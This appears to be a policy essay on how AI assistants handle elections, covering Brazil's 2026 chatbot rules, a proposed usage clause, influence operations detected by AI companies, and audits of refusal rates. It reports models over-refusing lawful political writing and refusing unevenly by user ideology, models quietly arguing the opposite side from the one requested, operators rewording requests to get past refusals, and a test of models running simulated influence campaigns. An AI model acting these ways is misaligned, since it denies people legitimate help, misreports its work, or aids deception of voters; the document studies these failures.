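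Critics mostly accepted the aims of the March rules but objected to gaps in the text. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, point out that the rules never define chatbots and do little about small AI companies with no office in Brazil. They also worry that the electoral court has become the country's main AI regulator because a general AI law is stuck in Congress. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, welcomed some changes to the draft but found parts of the final text ambiguous.

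"Prioritising" is probably the most ambiguous word. If a voter asks who is running for president, the assistant has to name somebody first.

### Whether assistants obeyed

Weeks after the rules took effect, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the "best candidates for the 2026 elections". All three ranked politicians, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box*. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Freitas had already ruled out running. The chatbots ranked President Lula between second and fifth, and either ranked his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, last or left him out. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

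AFP's test was small, but it found clear violations, since naming the best options is a recommendation under any reading of the rule. *Boca de IA* (2026), a larger test by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, put the same questions, about a dozen, to seven assistants in March, before the rules took effect, and again in May. Its result is more confusing, because the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%.

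| Assistant | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The increase doesn't show that companies ignored the rule. With so few questions, one answer moves an assistant's score by about nine points. ITS Rio also counted any ranking, whatever it was based on. In one of its examples, Claude declined to name the best candidate, then listed the main ones with their poll numbers. Many voters would call that answer neutral, and a newspaper could print the same list.

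In March, Meta AI refused election questions. Meta replaced the underlying model in April, and by May Meta AI ranked candidates in every answer. ITS Rio suggests that the new model may explain the difference. If so, an update that has nothing to do with elections can remove a local rule.

In September, a unit of Brazil's electoral court told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations, but a study of eight chatbots suggested otherwise, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports that just before the first round, the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that assistants avoided recommending anyone. But when they mentioned both leading candidates, they put Lula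 first 98.7% of the time. Caparroz adds that this isn't a sign of political preference, and listing a sitting president first is common. Still, a company could avoid the question by listing candidates alphabetically and telling users so.

Errors about the voting system may matter more than the order of names. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reports on a study by InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, which found that generative AI had reinforced distrust of the electoral system. An assistant can follow the ban on recommendations and still mislead people about whether their votes will be counted.

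### The October vote

Lula won Brazil's runoff on October 25. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for an annulment, after a last-minute decision to keep polls open for two more hours led to chaos at some polling places. During those two hours, an assistant that relied on the published timetable would have wrongly told voters that the polls had closed.

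Unlabelled AI content was common despite the rules. The fact-checking organisation Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between August 16 and the eve of the runoff, and 54% of them had no label (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026). The count includes only posts Lupa found, so it doesn't measure how many people complied with the rules. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, also describes avatars posing as political analysts.

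Brazilian electoral court decisions about deepfakes rose 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. Morales (2026) reports in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* that, shortly before the runoff, the court barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from posting falsehoods until the vote, with a fine of about US$20,000 per post. A US court would be very unlikely to issue such an order.

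The court can fine a Brazilian politician much more easily than a foreign AI company. The chatbot rule has no penalty of its own. A judge could impose daily fines, but the company could contest the amount. Neisser said in March that the court had years of agreements with social networks but no such relationship with OpenAI, and was unlikely to have one in time for this election.

### Strictest rule, local law or a shared floor

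A company could handle these differences by applying the strictest rule everywhere. Users would then get the same assistant in every country, and the company would never have to work out which country's rule applies. But the strictest rule is often strict for local reasons. South Korea's 90-day ban is tolerable because it is temporary. A company that applied it everywhere whenever any country was about to vote would never lift it, because there are so many elections around the world.

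Brazil's ban on ranking would also do harm if applied in other countries. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs a popular website, the Wahl-O-Mat, that asks voters about policies and then ranks parties by how closely each matches the voter's answers. The ban would stop an assistant from giving Germans a comparison that their government already provides.

Another option is to follow only local law. This respects each country's choices and spares a company in California from deciding what is best for voters in Seoul. But it would let the assistant write the false bribery story for an Australian federal election and refuse it for a state election in Adelaide, though the lie would be just as harmful in both. Voters in countries with weak laws would get the least protection. And where a government bans criticism of itself, the company would have to help enforce the ban.

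The best option is to apply one set of minimum rules everywhere and add rules for particular countries. The minimum rules are those the company would defend even if no law required them. Each added rule comes from a particular country's law and applies only to that country's elections.

| Subject | Everywhere | Examples of local additions |
|---|---|---|
| Voting procedures | No falsehoods about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote | A required link to the national election authority |
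| Claims about candidates | No accusations that the user has good reason to know are false | South Australia: extra care with misleading facts in ads |
| Synthetic media | No realistic fakes presented as records of real events | South Korea: none in campaigning for 90 days; Brazil: a blackout around the vote |
| Campaign ads | No invented supporters or false claims about who is paying | EU: a sponsor label and consent for targeting |
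| The assistant's own answers | Accurate and balanced | Brazil: no ranking or recommending candidates |

Each addition should have a start date, an end date if the law provides one, and a named person who checks for new rulings. The company should publish its additions so that a voter in São Paulo who asks for a recommendation can learn that Brazilian law prevents one, and won't assume that her question was improper.

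João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that complying with Brazil's rules could require structural changes, because making a separate version of a model for one election is hard. But a company may not need a separate version, since it can give the same model extra instructions for Brazilian users or check its answers before they appear. These measures are less reliable than training, because a persistent user may get around them, but the company can switch them off when the election ends.

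### When the user, the company and the voters are in different countries

Suppose a consultant in Lisbon uses an American company's assistant to write ads for Brazilian voters. The company should apply Brazil's rules to the content, because Brazilians will see the ads and be harmed if they are false. If the consultant asks for a synthetic clip of a candidate two days before the vote, Brazil's pre-election blackout applies even though she is in Portugal. EU privacy law still governs how she handles voters' data, and US law still binds the company.

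Several laws already apply according to where the audience is. The EU's advertising regulation covers ads shown in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based. Singapore's law against online falsehoods covers statements that reach people there, even if the speaker is abroad.

The country named in a request is usually better evidence of the intended audience than the user's internet address, which only shows the user's apparent location. Someone in Boston who asks for a leaflet about a São Paulo race is almost certainly writing for Brazilians. If the request doesn't mention a place and the answer depends on it, the assistant can ask.

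When a user wants advice on her own vote, the assistant should follow the rule for the country where she votes. A Brazilian living in Boston can vote in Brazil's presidential election, so Brazil's rule applies if she says she is choosing how to vote. An American student comparing the Brazilian candidates' experience for an essay isn't choosing a president, so the assistant can help her in full. Some Brazilian voters will claim to be American students, but this is tolerable because preventing it would require a company to check everyone's citizenship before discussing Brazil.

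Applying the law of the voters' country is a serious mistake when that law protects the people in power. For example, a journalist exiled in Berlin may be writing for voters at home, where criticising the president is a crime. That law keeps information from voters, and the company should follow their country's law only where it protects them from deception.

### Laws against "false news"

Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election. Police soon investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, under the act for claiming that someone had sabotaged his plane. He won the election, and Parliament repealed the act the following year. Russia's 2022 law against "false information" about its armed forces carries up to 15 years in prison. A Moscow councillor, Alexei Gorinov, got seven years for remarks at a council meeting about children dying in Ukraine.

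As written, these laws resemble a company's own ban on falsehoods. The main difference is who decides what is false. In Russia, courts treated the defence ministry's account of the war as the truth. In Singapore, ministers can order corrections themselves, and speakers can challenge the orders in court only afterwards. During elections, ministers hand this power to senior civil servants. In 2019 and early 2020, the first orders went mostly to opposition politicians and critics of the government. An Indian rule would have let a government unit identify false news about the government's own business, but the Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024.

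A company should adopt a law against false statements as policy only if it would be willing to defend the same rule in a country with a different government. A ban on false polling dates easily meets this test. A law should fail if it lets ministers decide whether criticism of them is false, or if it punishes opinions or true statements that embarrass the state. The company should also examine how officials have enforced the law, because they may have used a reasonably worded law to prosecute only one side.

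Democracies can have laws that fail in part. Brazil requires online services to remove claims that discredit its electronic voting system if they are false or lack technical proof. Removing false claims is sensible, but the requirement for proof could catch a security researcher who has found a possible flaw and needs help describing it before anyone has confirmed it. A company has to obey the rule where it applies to its service in Brazil, but it shouldn't teach its model that every unproven criticism of a voting machine is disinformation. Another Brazilian rule, as Justice Dias Toffoli described it in a TSE bulletin (2026), is also too broad to copy. He said that campaigns may not use chatbots or robots to boost content, even if it is true.

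A company must still obey a law that it declines to adopt as policy. If a valid order requires it to block an answer, it can block the answer in that country only, tell users that a legal restriction applies, and publish the order if the law allows. It shouldn't have the assistant repeat the government's version as fact. Users at least know to look elsewhere if the assistant says it can't discuss a massacre, but they may stop looking if it says the massacre never happened.

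A government might make demands that the company shouldn't meet even in part. It might demand the names of users who asked about the massacre, or threaten to arrest the company's local staff unless the assistant endorses the official account. Before entering a country, the company should decide which demands would make it leave, and it should avoid keeping staff or user records there that officials could use as leverage.

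## Writing the rule and deciding individual requests

Most political requests involve neither a censor nor a court order. A volunteer wants a flyer by this afternoon, and the assistant has a few seconds to decide whether to write it. It can decide by asking six questions in order:

1. Would it tell people something false about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote?
2. Would people take an invented event, document or quotation for a real one?
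3. Does it claim to come from, or have the support of, people who haven't agreed to it?
4. Does it state as fact a claim that the user has good reason to know is false?
5. Does it exceed the company's limit on bulk campaign messages, if there is one?
6. Does a rule for the country where the audience votes forbid it?

If every answer is no, the assistant should help fully, whatever the user's politics.

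Voting procedure comes first because a mistake there can make someone lose her vote, and because the answer is usually on an election office's website. The question of whether a user knows that a claim is false comes later because answering it can take several messages. Bulk limits and local rules come last because they can block honest work. If the assistant has found no other fault by then, it can tell the user that her message is honest but exceeds a limit. The review continues after a yes to one question, since a user who corrects the date on a flyer may leave an invented endorsement in place.

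The assistant needs a definition of campaigning only for the limit on bulk messages and some local rules. Otherwise, it doesn't have to decide whether a request is "political", a word that Minnesota couldn't define for its poll workers. An invented quotation, for example, is a problem in any ad, political or commercial. Threats don't need a special election rule either. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid threats and intimidation of any kind, which would cover a boss's request for a memo telling staff they'll lose their jobs if they vote.

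Anthropic instructs Claude to treat a request for persuasive writing as a request for the best case the position's defenders would make, even if Claude strongly disagrees with the position. Claude may decline on grounds of harm only when the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children or calls for targeted political violence. A reviewer can check for bias by swapping the names. The two ads can differ where the candidates' records differ, but if the assistant writes a harsh ad about Dana Whitlock's voting record and hesitates over the same kind of ad about her opponent's, it is basing its decision on something other than the six questions.

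### Ten requests

| Request | Deciding fact | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided op-ed against the sales tax | The teacher will sign it, and her figures match public records | Write it |
| An attack ad about Whitlock's votes | The legislature's website confirms the votes | Write it, as harshly as the user likes |
| The same ad with an invented quotation | Whitlock never said it | Write the ad without the quotation and look for a real one |
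| A reminder with the wrong closing time for the polls | The election office gives a different time | Put in the right time; decline if the user insists on the wrong one |
| A labelled parody clip of Whitlock | Viewers will know it's a joke, even if someone reposts the clip alone | Make it |
| Three hundred letters from invented residents | The residents don't exist | Decline; offer one letter for the user to sign |
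| A letter template for a tenants' group | Real members will read it and choose whether to sign | Write it |
| Thousands of different emails to donors | Whether the company limits bulk messages | Follow the company's limit; check the shared facts either way |
| An essay arguing that an election was stolen | What evidence supports each claim | Argue from real evidence; leave out claims that records disprove |
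| Examples of voter-suppression messages for training poll workers | An imaginary county serves the training just as well | Write labelled examples set in an imaginary county |

Anthropic also has Claude end persuasive pieces with opposing views or factual disputes. For the op-ed, the opposing views belong after the draft, since the teacher asked for only one side. Factual corrections have to go into the draft itself, because newspaper readers won't see the assistant's notes.

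Invented quotations are an easy case. Under Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude avoids persuasive content that attributes them to real public figures. But the same sentence also covers creative writing about real, named public figures. Read literally, that would rule out a parody script about a real senator, even though Anthropic's usage policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody" from its ban on impersonation. A company should check that its instructions to the model and its rules for the public permit the same things, because a user whose request is refused can't tell which one was the reason.

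Whether the donor emails are allowed depends mainly on the company, because OpenAI forbids scaled campaign messaging and Anthropic doesn't. But an email that promises a wealthy supporter will match every gift, when no such supporter exists, is dishonest however many people receive it, and can break either company's rules.

The stolen-election essay is harder, partly because some elections have been stolen. In 2019 North Carolina's elections board ordered a new congressional election after hearing evidence that an operative working for the Republican candidate had run an illegal absentee-ballot scheme. An assistant that refused all such essays would refuse an accurate one about that race, and it would also help governments that rig their elections.

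An essay about the 2020 US presidential election could argue that officials changed voting rules too late or without proper authority, which is a legal dispute. It shouldn't state as fact that machines switched enough votes to decide Georgia, because workers there counted the paper ballots by hand and confirmed who had won. If a student needs that claim for a debate, the assistant can present it as an allegation and include the result of the hand count.

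Someone training poll workers might ask an assistant to translate a real voting hoax. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) generally lets the assistant translate or paraphrase restricted text that the user supplies, on the theory that someone who already has the text gains little. That theory doesn't suit a voting hoax, because a translation can reach voters who couldn't read the original. Douglass Mackey, for example, posted one of his text-to-vote images in Spanish. The assistant can still help the trainer by putting a label and the correct information in the same sentence as the translated hoax.

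### Replies between full help and refusal

Several of these replies fall between full help and refusal. The assistant can correct a claim if a record shows what is true. It can add a disclosure if one more fact would make the message honest, such as that AI translated the candidate's speech. Or it can drop one element and write the rest.

In an example from OpenAI, a user wants a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The assistant declines, but offers to help with a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. This drops more of the request than it needs to. The assistant only needs to drop the appeal to John's insecurities, since a letter telling him that the mayor cut the bus route he takes to work would be like an ordinary conversation between neighbours.

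OpenAI is just as cautious when a user asks to be persuaded. In another of its examples, a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for one candidate asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant gives him neutral information on the issues he cares about and general arguments for the other candidate, but doesn't tailor the arguments to his life. OpenAI reasons that people could otherwise get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. People could do this, but most experiments have found that tailoring makes arguments only slightly more persuasive, so OpenAI is turning down an honest request to prevent a fairly small harm.

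Asking about purpose helps only if the answer would change the reply. Asking "Who will sign these?" distinguishes the tenants' template from the letters from invented residents, even though both could contain the same sentences about rent. Asking "Which county is this for?" lets the assistant look up the right closing time. Asking "Is this for a legitimate purpose?" is nearly useless because everyone will say yes. The assistant should also ask few questions, because a volunteer who is asked too many will write the flyer without its help.

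An assistant shouldn't show disapproval by writing a poor draft. A user can complain about a refusal, but if she gets a dull op-ed, she may just conclude that her argument was weak. If the assistant leaves something out, it should tell her what and why, then put full effort into the rest.

### A model clause

A company could fit most of this into a short clause:

> You may use the assistant to argue for or against any candidate, party, ballot measure or policy, however one-sided the argument. You may not use it to create, translate or adapt material likely to make people:
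>
> - believe something false about when, where or how to vote, who may vote, whether a vote will count, or what happens to people because they voted;
> - mistake an invented event, document or quotation for a real one; or
> - think a message comes from, or has the support of, people who have not agreed to it.
>
> You also may not use it to state as fact a claim about a candidate or issue that you know a reliable record contradicts.

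The permission comes first so that users and reviewers know that taking a side is allowed. If a policy contains only prohibitions, a nervous reviewer may assume that all advocacy is suspect, and the teacher has no clause to cite when she appeals. "Create, translate or adapt" includes polishing a hoax that the user has already written.

Under the wording "likely to make people", reviewers consider the effect on the audience rather than the user's motives. The wording also removes the need for a list of exceptions, because a county clerk's warning about a hoax is unlikely to make anyone believe it, and so is an obvious joke. Anthropic forbids impersonation but exempts parody that is "clearly disclosed", so it is unclear whether an unlabelled joke that nobody could mistake for the truth is allowed. "Likely" is also better than "could", because almost any parody could confuse somebody and would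 therefore seem to fall under a rule like OpenAI's, which forbids using a person's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity".

The list of voting subjects includes "because they voted" so that it covers robocalls like the ones threatening mail voters with debt collectors. "Invented" means the thing never happened or never existed. A quotation cut so that it reverses the speaker's meaning counts as invented, but a brightened photograph doesn't, and the company should mention this in its guidance to reviewers.

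The wording "people who have not agreed to it" allows ghostwriting and templates, because the senator and the tenants agree to the words before they use them. It also allows anonymous leaflets. Anthropic goes further and forbids users to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence public opinion. Read literally, that ban covers a tenant who leaves her name off a leaflet she paid for herself.

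"State as fact" doesn't cover opinions, predictions or claims that the draft attributes to someone else. "Know" should cover users who have seen the record and can't dispute it, and users who refuse to look at it. A "reliable record" might be a roll-call vote, a complete recording or an official count. The model's memory isn't one, since it may be out of date or wrong.

Bulk limits and local rules aren't in the clause because they change more often. A company can publish them separately, with dates, and leave the main text unchanged.

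### Words that reviewers will read differently

The clause also avoids "misleading", "divisive" and "unduly influence", which many policy writers would be tempted to include.

Suppose one flyer quotes only the higher estimate of what the sales tax costs, and a rival flyer quotes only the lower one. A reviewer may, in good faith, call whichever flyer she disagrees with misleading. The stolen-election essay raises the same problem at Anthropic, whose ban on "false or misleading information" covers election security. A cautious reviewer could cite the ban to refuse the whole essay, even though Anthropic instructs Claude to write the best case.

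"Divisive" is worse, because ballot measures inherently divide people. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes were very divisive. People also tend to notice division when someone attacks a view they hold, so a reviewer may unknowingly apply the word far more often to one party's leaflets than to the other's.

"Unduly influence" gives reviewers nothing to measure, though it sounds more legal. All campaigning is meant to influence people, and "unduly" doesn't specify how much is too much. When the British Parliament rewrote the election offence of undue influence in 2022, it listed the forbidden acts, including threats of violence and deceiving voters about how an election is run. A company can likewise name the acts it wants to forbid, such as threats.

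Less obvious words can also make a rule's scope unclear. Anthropic forbids users to "encourage, glorify or facilitate" the disruption of electoral or civic processes. "Facilitate" plainly covers a plan to block a vote count, but "glorify" might cover a poem honouring the suffragettes, because they interrupted many political meetings.

Having a model make the decisions doesn't solve this. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two AI graders applied the same written standard of even-handedness to pairs of political answers but seemed to weight its parts differently. Claude, one of the graders, put more emphasis on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against developers' written rules, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is an old model,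 and vague wording may not explain its lower score, but "manipulation" is at least as hard to define as "misleading".

Policy writers can usually replace a vague word by asking what fact would prove that somebody had broken the rule. For "misleading", that fact might be a false belief about the polling date, and for "unduly influence", it might be a bribe or a threat. For "divisive", there is often no such fact, so the company should delete the word.

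### What a single conversation can't settle

Even a precise clause is hard to apply if the deciding fact lies outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that produced articles for about 70 news websites. In many of its requests, the user supplied a news story and asked for a version with a particular political slant, a fixed length and three or four internal links. Taken alone, these requests would have looked like the routine editing that publishers and marketing firms ask for every day.

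The requests looked very different when viewed together. The account had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. The websites posed as independent local newsrooms and credited their articles to journalists who didn't exist. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. More than 250 fake accounts on X helped spread the network's content. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France that seemed to support whichever side was paying.

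Requests for opposite political slants would be weak evidence of deception on their own, since a debating coach or an honest agency with clients in two parties might make them too. LKM's operation was deceptive because it invented journalists and presented 70 connected sites as unrelated. Anthropic needed evidence from outside Claude to establish that, such as when the operator registered the domains and where it hosted the sites.

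Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, although most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic picked this case because it was notable, and doesn't report how many innocent publishers its systems flagged, so outsiders can't judge how often such reviews go wrong.

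Other operators reveal their intent in a single message. Anthropic found an account in Kenya that ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. An assistant can refuse that request immediately. But a refusal doesn't stop the operator from trying another company, and Anthropic found this one only after OpenAI told it about repeat abuse on OpenAI's platform.

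Account-level review can also be unfair to particular opinions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that wrote comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely believe this, and the posts linked to real news stories, so a reviewer who saw only the text would have had little reason to object. OpenAI's evidence was that the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs, posed as Americans and uploaded a work report about evading detection on social media.

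The language and the VPNs are weak evidence, since an immigrant in Ohio might write in Chinese and use a VPN. The invented Americans and the work report are much stronger evidence. The difference matters because OpenAI depends on data centres and has an obvious interest in silencing people who object to them. When a company investigates its own critics, it should let an outsider check the evidence before it publishes an accusation.

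### Refusing a request or suspending an account

The company should require much stronger evidence to suspend an account than to refuse a request, because a mistaken refusal usually loses the user one draft, while a mistaken suspension also takes away the campaign's budget spreadsheet and volunteer rota.

However, refusal alone doesn't always stop the wider operation behind a request. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which refusing to write one plan couldn't have stopped.

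The two kinds of enforcement therefore need different staff and tools. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that look for signs of violations and a separate team that investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic also tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they broke the policy. That is a good rule for any company, because blocks will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken block shouldn't count against the user.

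Trying again after a refusal doesn't prove guilt either. Anthropic reports that the operator of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform responded to Claude's refusals by negotiating cleaner wording and continuing the same project. The retired teacher would also try again if the assistant wrongly refused her op-ed. A reviewer should check whether the user removed what was wrong with the request or only described it more politely.

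Account-level review also means employees may read people's political conversations. The company should start a review only when it sees a sign of deception, such as one payment card used for forty accounts, and never because of the opinions in the drafts. If it decides that a user broke a rule, it should tell her which one, unless doing so would help an organised operation avoid detection in the future.

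OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions. Before an election, speed matters as much as fairness, because winning an appeal after the vote doesn't help a campaign. In the final weeks, the company should decide such appeals within a day or two and let the campaign download its existing work in the meantime. But if an account is sending voters to the wrong polling place, the company should cut off its access before hearing the appeal.

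## Measuring over-refusal and under-refusal

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that users complain about, and someone who gets help with a hoax won't complain. A company therefore has to test for over-refusal and under-refusal together, because an assistant that refused every request containing the word "election" would get a perfect score on a test made up only of requests for hoaxes.

### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

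An assistant that refuses a senator and a first-time school board candidate equally often still favours the senator, whose well-funded campaign can hire a copywriter. If an assistant won't translate a civic group's voter guide into Vietnamese because the guide mentions candidates, the group has to find a volunteer who can, and voters who read only Vietnamese have to wait. Over-refusal also leaves a teacher without the two opposing speeches she wanted for a civics class, and a researcher without sample hoaxes for her filter.

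Much election-related use is harmless. Around the 2024 US presidential election, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics in about two-thirds of election-related conversations, and asked for translations or teaching material in others, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, from warnings to bans. Most violations involved campaigning, so some of the users who faced enforcement had probably asked for work that Anthropic has allowed since changing its policy in 2025.

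### What audits have found

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has audited chatbots twice. Its 2024 report found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and would often argue one side of an issue but not the other (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*). The second audit, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), tested eight models with 64 lawful but controversial requests each. Some requests asked for the arguments behind a position, and others for a Facebook post promoting it. The table shows how many requests each model accepted.

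| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | Posts, same company's model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | Not reported |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 0% |
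| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | Not reported |

Claude supplied arguments every time but refused about four in ten requests for posts. It may have been following Anthropic's ban on promoting political issues, which was still in force when the auditors sent their prompts between August 26 and September 10, 2025, and ended on September 15. If so, the refusals reflect the policy more than the model.

The auditors chose the topics themselves, sent each prompt once and wrote only in English, so 58% isn't the rate at which Claude accepted real users' requests. All eight models are now old. Newer models are still worth testing for the gap between arguments and posts, because a volunteer is more likely to need a post than an argument.

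Counting refusals can also miss cases where a model complies but argues the wrong side. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no". None of the models refused. But when asked for social media posts arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote posts arguing "yes" 22% of the time. For example, DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture" when asked to oppose $1.1 billion in funding for it.

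GPT-4o classified which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders only 89% of the time. This disagreement is unlikely to explain the result, since by the same classification Gemini switched sides in only about 3% of such posts. Some of the requests were perverse, though. One asked for a post arguing that event organisers shouldn't always put safety first. A model might reasonably refuse to argue that, but if it argues the other side instead, it should tell the user.

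DisElect, an older benchmark, tests for both kinds of error with 50 good-faith election questions and 2,200 prompts for spreading falsehoods about British elections. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and reported results for 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Only three, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test.

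Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the good-faith questions, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the subject of elections. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of those, so a model could reject some hoaxes without turning away honest voters. (With only 50 questions, its true rate of wrongful refusal could still have been almost 6%.)

The models were also stricter about members of Parliament than about voting, where refusals matter more. They explicitly refused 12.4% of the prompts about MPs but only 6.8% of those about voting, such as a request for a false claim that library cards are valid voter ID. Evasive replies were slightly more common on voting, which narrows the gap. The three models that refused prompts turned down right-wing personas more often than left-wing ones, and refused to write falsehoods about Labour MPs more often than about Conservative MPs, so both differences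 would have disadvantaged the right.

Some newer models still refuse unevenly. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) paired questions from national election surveys with short biographies of an imaginary user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time when the user was conservative and 16.2% when the user was liberal. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 13.5% and 3.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time overall, with no clear gap.

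These questions asked for the model's own rating of a political statement, and Anthropic tells Claude to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself by default, so each of Claude's refusals may have been correct. But Claude refused conservatives and liberals at different rates, when it should have refused them equally often.

### Google's silence and the cost of answering

In 2024 Google had its Gemini chatbot decline election questions and send users to its search engine. Google has since partly lifted that restriction. In June 2026 Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, answered election queries, while the default search page still left out AI content about elections.

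Answering election questions can also mislead voters. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The article drew on a study that the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics from seven AI products were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong on about one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

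Refusing to answer would also have withheld the roughly six in seven answers that were right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the voter gets instead. A link to the election office works well for a question about polling hours, but it is little use to somebody who wants to understand what the sales-tax measure would do.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its models handle both harmful and legitimate election requests. In April 2026 it reported results from 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

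If Anthropic ran each prompt once, a score of 99.8% means that Sonnet made one mistake. The score combines two kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet refused an honest user or helped a dishonest one. This hardly matters for a single mistake, but it would matter a great deal for a worse model, since a model that refused everything would score 50%, the same as one that refused nothing.

Anthropic also does not give margins of error or separate voting hoaxes from disputed claims about candidates. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* is more precise about harmless requests in general, giving a separate wrongful refusal rate of 0.08%, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

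The choice of prompts also affects what a score means. For the earlier tests described in Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), outside experts tried questions on the model by hand, and then a language model wrote hundreds more in the same style. Staff checked 64 of over 700 questions about European elections and judged 89% of those relevant. Anthropic says its 2026 prompts reflect how people really talk to Claude about elections, but prompts can do that without being a random sample of what people ask.

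A second test used longer simulated conversations in which a user builds an influence operation step by step with fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic adds that the models people use have extra monitoring and a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation.

Anthropic does not describe a matching set of long, honest conversations. A campaign volunteer might ask for slogans, then for posts in several styles, then for replies to critics, and an influence operation might begin in roughly the same way. A model that had learned to refuse requests that follow this sequence would do well on Anthropic's test even though it would wrongly refuse the volunteer.

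In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn election tests with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported that the model produced fewer "failed and borderline responses" than Opus 4.8. Grading some replies as borderline is an improvement because many political replies are partly right. A reply might, for example, correct a polling date but leave in an invented endorsement.

In the remaining test in the April report, models had to plan and run whole influence operations without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos test, the models worked on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents, and one of the two scenarios was a voter-suppression campaign.

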